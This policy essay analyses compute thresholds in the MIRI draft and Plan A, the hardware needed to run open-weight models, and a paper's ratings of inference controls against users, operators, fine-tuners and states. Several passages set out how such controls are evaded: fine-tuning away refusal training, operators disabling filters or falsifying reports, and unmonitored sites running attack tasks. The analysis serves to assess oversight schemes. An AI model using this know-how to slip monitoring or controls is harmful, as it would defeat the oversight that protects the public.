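Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The MIRI draft does not try to, and Alexander writes that Plan A would not search for existing copies either. The importance of this gap depends on how far these models lag behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says new capabilities are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects open models to match Claude Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends hold. A duty to encrypt could stop developers from publishing the weights of future models, but each year before it took effect would add another generation of published ones.

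The hardware needed to run such a model depends mostly on memory. For example, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, which is no longer new, take up 671 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits each and half of that at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the largest consumer graphics cards have about 32 GB. The table includes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller OpenAI model, because its training run falls inside MIRI's band.

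| Model and number format | Memory for the weights | H100s | 32 GB graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 671 GB | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 336 GB | 5 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 8-bit | About 20 GB | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 4-bit | About 10 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimums because users' text also takes up memory. H100 servers usually contain eight chips, so an operator would use two servers for the 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 and one for the 4-bit version. The 4-bit version may give slightly worse answers.

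The MIRI draft would let a site keep up to 16 H100 equivalents without monitoring. That is two servers, enough to run DeepSeek-V3 in either format. Running this model at a tenth of their peak speed, 16 H100s could process about 22,000 tokens per second, or 1.9 billion a day. AISI's simulated network attack takes at least 30 million tokens, so one unmonitored site could make up to about 60 attempts a day. DeepSeek-V3 is probably too weak to complete the attack, but a newer open model of a similar size might succeed.

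An allowance measured in H100 equivalents also limits memory poorly. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory. Sixteen H200s count as 16 H100 equivalents but hold 2,256 GB, enough for a model three times the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per weight.

MIRI's allowance of 16 H100s makes more sense for its original purpose of stopping dangerous training. MIRI calculated that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years on that many chips. But they can still do a lot of inference, so a scheme that controls how models are run would need a lower allowance. It would have to be at most four H100s to exclude the 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, and even a single H100 would be enough to run gpt-oss-20b.

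### Phones, computers and graphics cards

Plan A's estimate for consumer devices also concerns training. Alexander reports that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Slow connections and small memories make each device much less useful than its speed suggests. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, he writes, and it used AI chips, not phones. A government that tried to enlist so many devices could not keep the effort secret.

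Consumer hardware could matter for medium-sized models long before it could produce a leading one. If the leading model in question takes 10^27 FLOP, the largest decentralised run would have been around 10^24, the top of MIRI's band. If the number of devices needed fell in proportion, a run of that size would need only one phone or computer in every 10,000 to 20,000. This calculation is crude, because Plan A's figure may assume a different size of run, and smaller runs may be easier or harder to divide among devices.

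Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. One graphics card can run gpt-oss-20b, and a computer without an AI chip can run a larger model slowly if it has enough ordinary memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, or about 18.5 GB in 4-bit format, so a machine that reads 400 GB per second from memory could write at most about 20 tokens per second. That is fast enough for one conversation but too slow for a service with thousands of customers.

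A permit scheme could extend to consumer cards, but this would affect many more people. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt these cards. Plan A would also leave existing devices alone, but it proposes considering a tax, tradable limits or redesigned chips if production were on course to reach about twice its current level. Alexander expects this to happen in the mid-2030s on current trends, or earlier if AI causes an economic boom. A redesign that stopped graphics cards from training models would not necessarily stop them from running models.

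### How falling training costs move the band

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so models with a given ability move down through the band over time. *Beyond Training* takes its figure, a threefold fall each year in the computation needed for training, from earlier research and gives no range of error. Aguirre's figure, for image recognition, is slightly lower.

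The higher rates in the table are assumptions, not measurements of training costs, and are included to show how much the results depend on the rate. Today, 16 H100s need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time the same chips would need, a year from now, to produce an equally capable model.

| Annual fall in computation | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time on 16 H100s after one year |
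|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4 months |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 46 days |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 12 days |

In some estimates, the cost of running a model does fall as fast as 60-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla's median for a standard set of tests was a 73-fold fall a year, and Astral Codex Ten says the price of a text token falls about 40-fold a year. These figures include the effects of cheaper chips, smaller models and price competition, so they don't show that the computation needed for training falls as fast.

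The top of both MIRI's band and Aguirre's is a hundred times the bottom. If the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, then in 4.2 years a developer could use a run at the bottom of the band to match a model that needs a run at the top today. If the thresholds stayed the same, the next model with those abilities would fall below the band and outside the scheme.

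The case for lowering thresholds is that if a regulator decided an ability required encryption and permits, that ability would be no safer once models could learn it with less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, MIRI's Strict Threshold would have to drop to 10^23 FLOP in about two years and 10^22 in about four to keep covering the same ability.

Each time the regulator lowered the threshold, it would also have to shrink the exemption for small sites and register more universities and small companies. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so an unmonitored site could exceed the new Strict Threshold in little more than a week. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, accepts that this problem limits Plan A too. Once academic hardware can produce a dangerous model, he writes, neither government could trust the other, because anyone might be hiding a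 few scattered machines. He wants the two countries to finish making AI safe before that happens.

The threefold rate may overstate how quickly people outside a scheme benefit, since they have to learn the new methods first. They would learn them more slowly if companies kept their research secret. Plan A would instead require leading companies to publish their research, which would prevent one company from dominating but would also help anyone with hidden chips.

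### Ansari's ratings against users, fine-tuners, operators and states

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examines who could defeat controls on inference. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, most of which cloud companies already sell in some form, against 12 kinds of adversary. These were the model's developer, its operator, a user and someone who fine-tunes it, each with low, medium or state-level resources. He rated each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each adversary, and chose the lower rating when in doubt.

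| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 adequate | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Operator | 9 of 20 adequate | 2 of 20 | None |

Controls work best against ordinary users because companies designed them to restrict those users. An operator who runs the machines can switch off a filter or report false numbers. Ansari rates only two mechanisms adequate against an operator with medium resources: attestation by a secure enclave, and digital signatures on an AI agent's use of tools. Both depend on cryptography rather than the operator's cooperation.

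A state can run models on its own hardware, outside the platforms that most of the mechanisms depend on. Ansari judges enclave attestation, signatures and rate limits to be partly effective against a state. He includes rate limits because he thinks even a state has to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems doubtful for a state with its own data centres and a published model. The chip controls in a permit scheme would work better against a state, but only on chips that have them.

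Fine-tuning defeats a different set of controls, because someone who can change the weights can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Ansari therefore rates output filtering inadequate against a fine-tuner with medium resources. He rates off-switches, rules on agents' actions and sandboxes (isolated spaces where an AI agent can act) as partial at that level and inadequate against a state. These ratings are strict, because a separate filter, a permit that a chip checks, a limit on the customer's account or a decision to suspend the customer can keep working after the weights change, as long as the fine-tuner doesn't also control the platform. Encryption prevents the attack if nobody can alter the weights without approval.

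The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on published papers and companies' documentation from May 2026. Ansari did not test the systems by attacking them. A second person rated a random sample of seven mechanisms and gave five the same rating, but this checked only how ready the mechanisms were for use, not how well they resist adversaries. Some ratings assume that unfinished mechanisms already work as planned, or that regulators require the strongest version on the market.

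At least two ratings look questionable. Enclave attestation is rated adequate against an operator with medium resources but not against one with low resources, although anything that stops the stronger operator should also stop the weaker one. Reports of a model's test results are rated adequate against fine-tuners of every level, because the tests would show that the model had changed. Ansari himself flags this second rating for reconsideration, since a capable adversary could skip the tests or submit a different model.

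Ansari also leaves consumer hardware and privately run open weights outside the ratings. A person who runs a published model on a home computer has no provider to meter requests or suspend an account. He concludes that only controls on the hardware itself could reach such a person, and existing consumer hardware lacks them.

### What a leaky scheme could still slow

Aarne and Petrie expect some people to get small amounts of unregistered computing power whatever governments do, but they think this would probably not stop a scheme from governing the most powerful models. Supporters of controls on inference can make a similar argument about large-scale use. If permits covered everything except Plan A's missing 1.5 per cent, the uncontrolled chips could do only about one sixty-fifth as much work as the controlled ones. A company could not serve hundreds of millions of people, or replace a large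 part of a country's office workers, on hidden hardware.

Evasion also costs money. Smuggled chips can sell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. That markup would be a significant expense for a buyer of 100,000 chips, who would also need a building, a power supply and many employees who might reveal the operation. Ansari adds that cloud computing capacity is unevenly distributed, and that countries with little of it have hardly any influence over training. For them, rules about how models are run may be the only effective ones available, even if some users evade them.

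This defence is convincing when the danger depends on the total amount of inference in the world, as it does for the speed of AI research or the effect on jobs. It is much weaker for crime. A gang that needs 16 chips might pay $1 million instead of $500,000, and could then run about 60 large tasks a day. Honest operators would still have to follow the rules, so a security company waiting for an exemption could have less access to AI than the attackers it was trying to stop.

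If all new chips had the controls, uncontrolled chips would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, and an operator who relied on them would fall further behind. Uncontrolled chips would therefore matter less over time in a race between companies or states. But better methods would let the same old chips train and run more capable models, so the harm that one person could do with a few of them would keep growing until they wore out.
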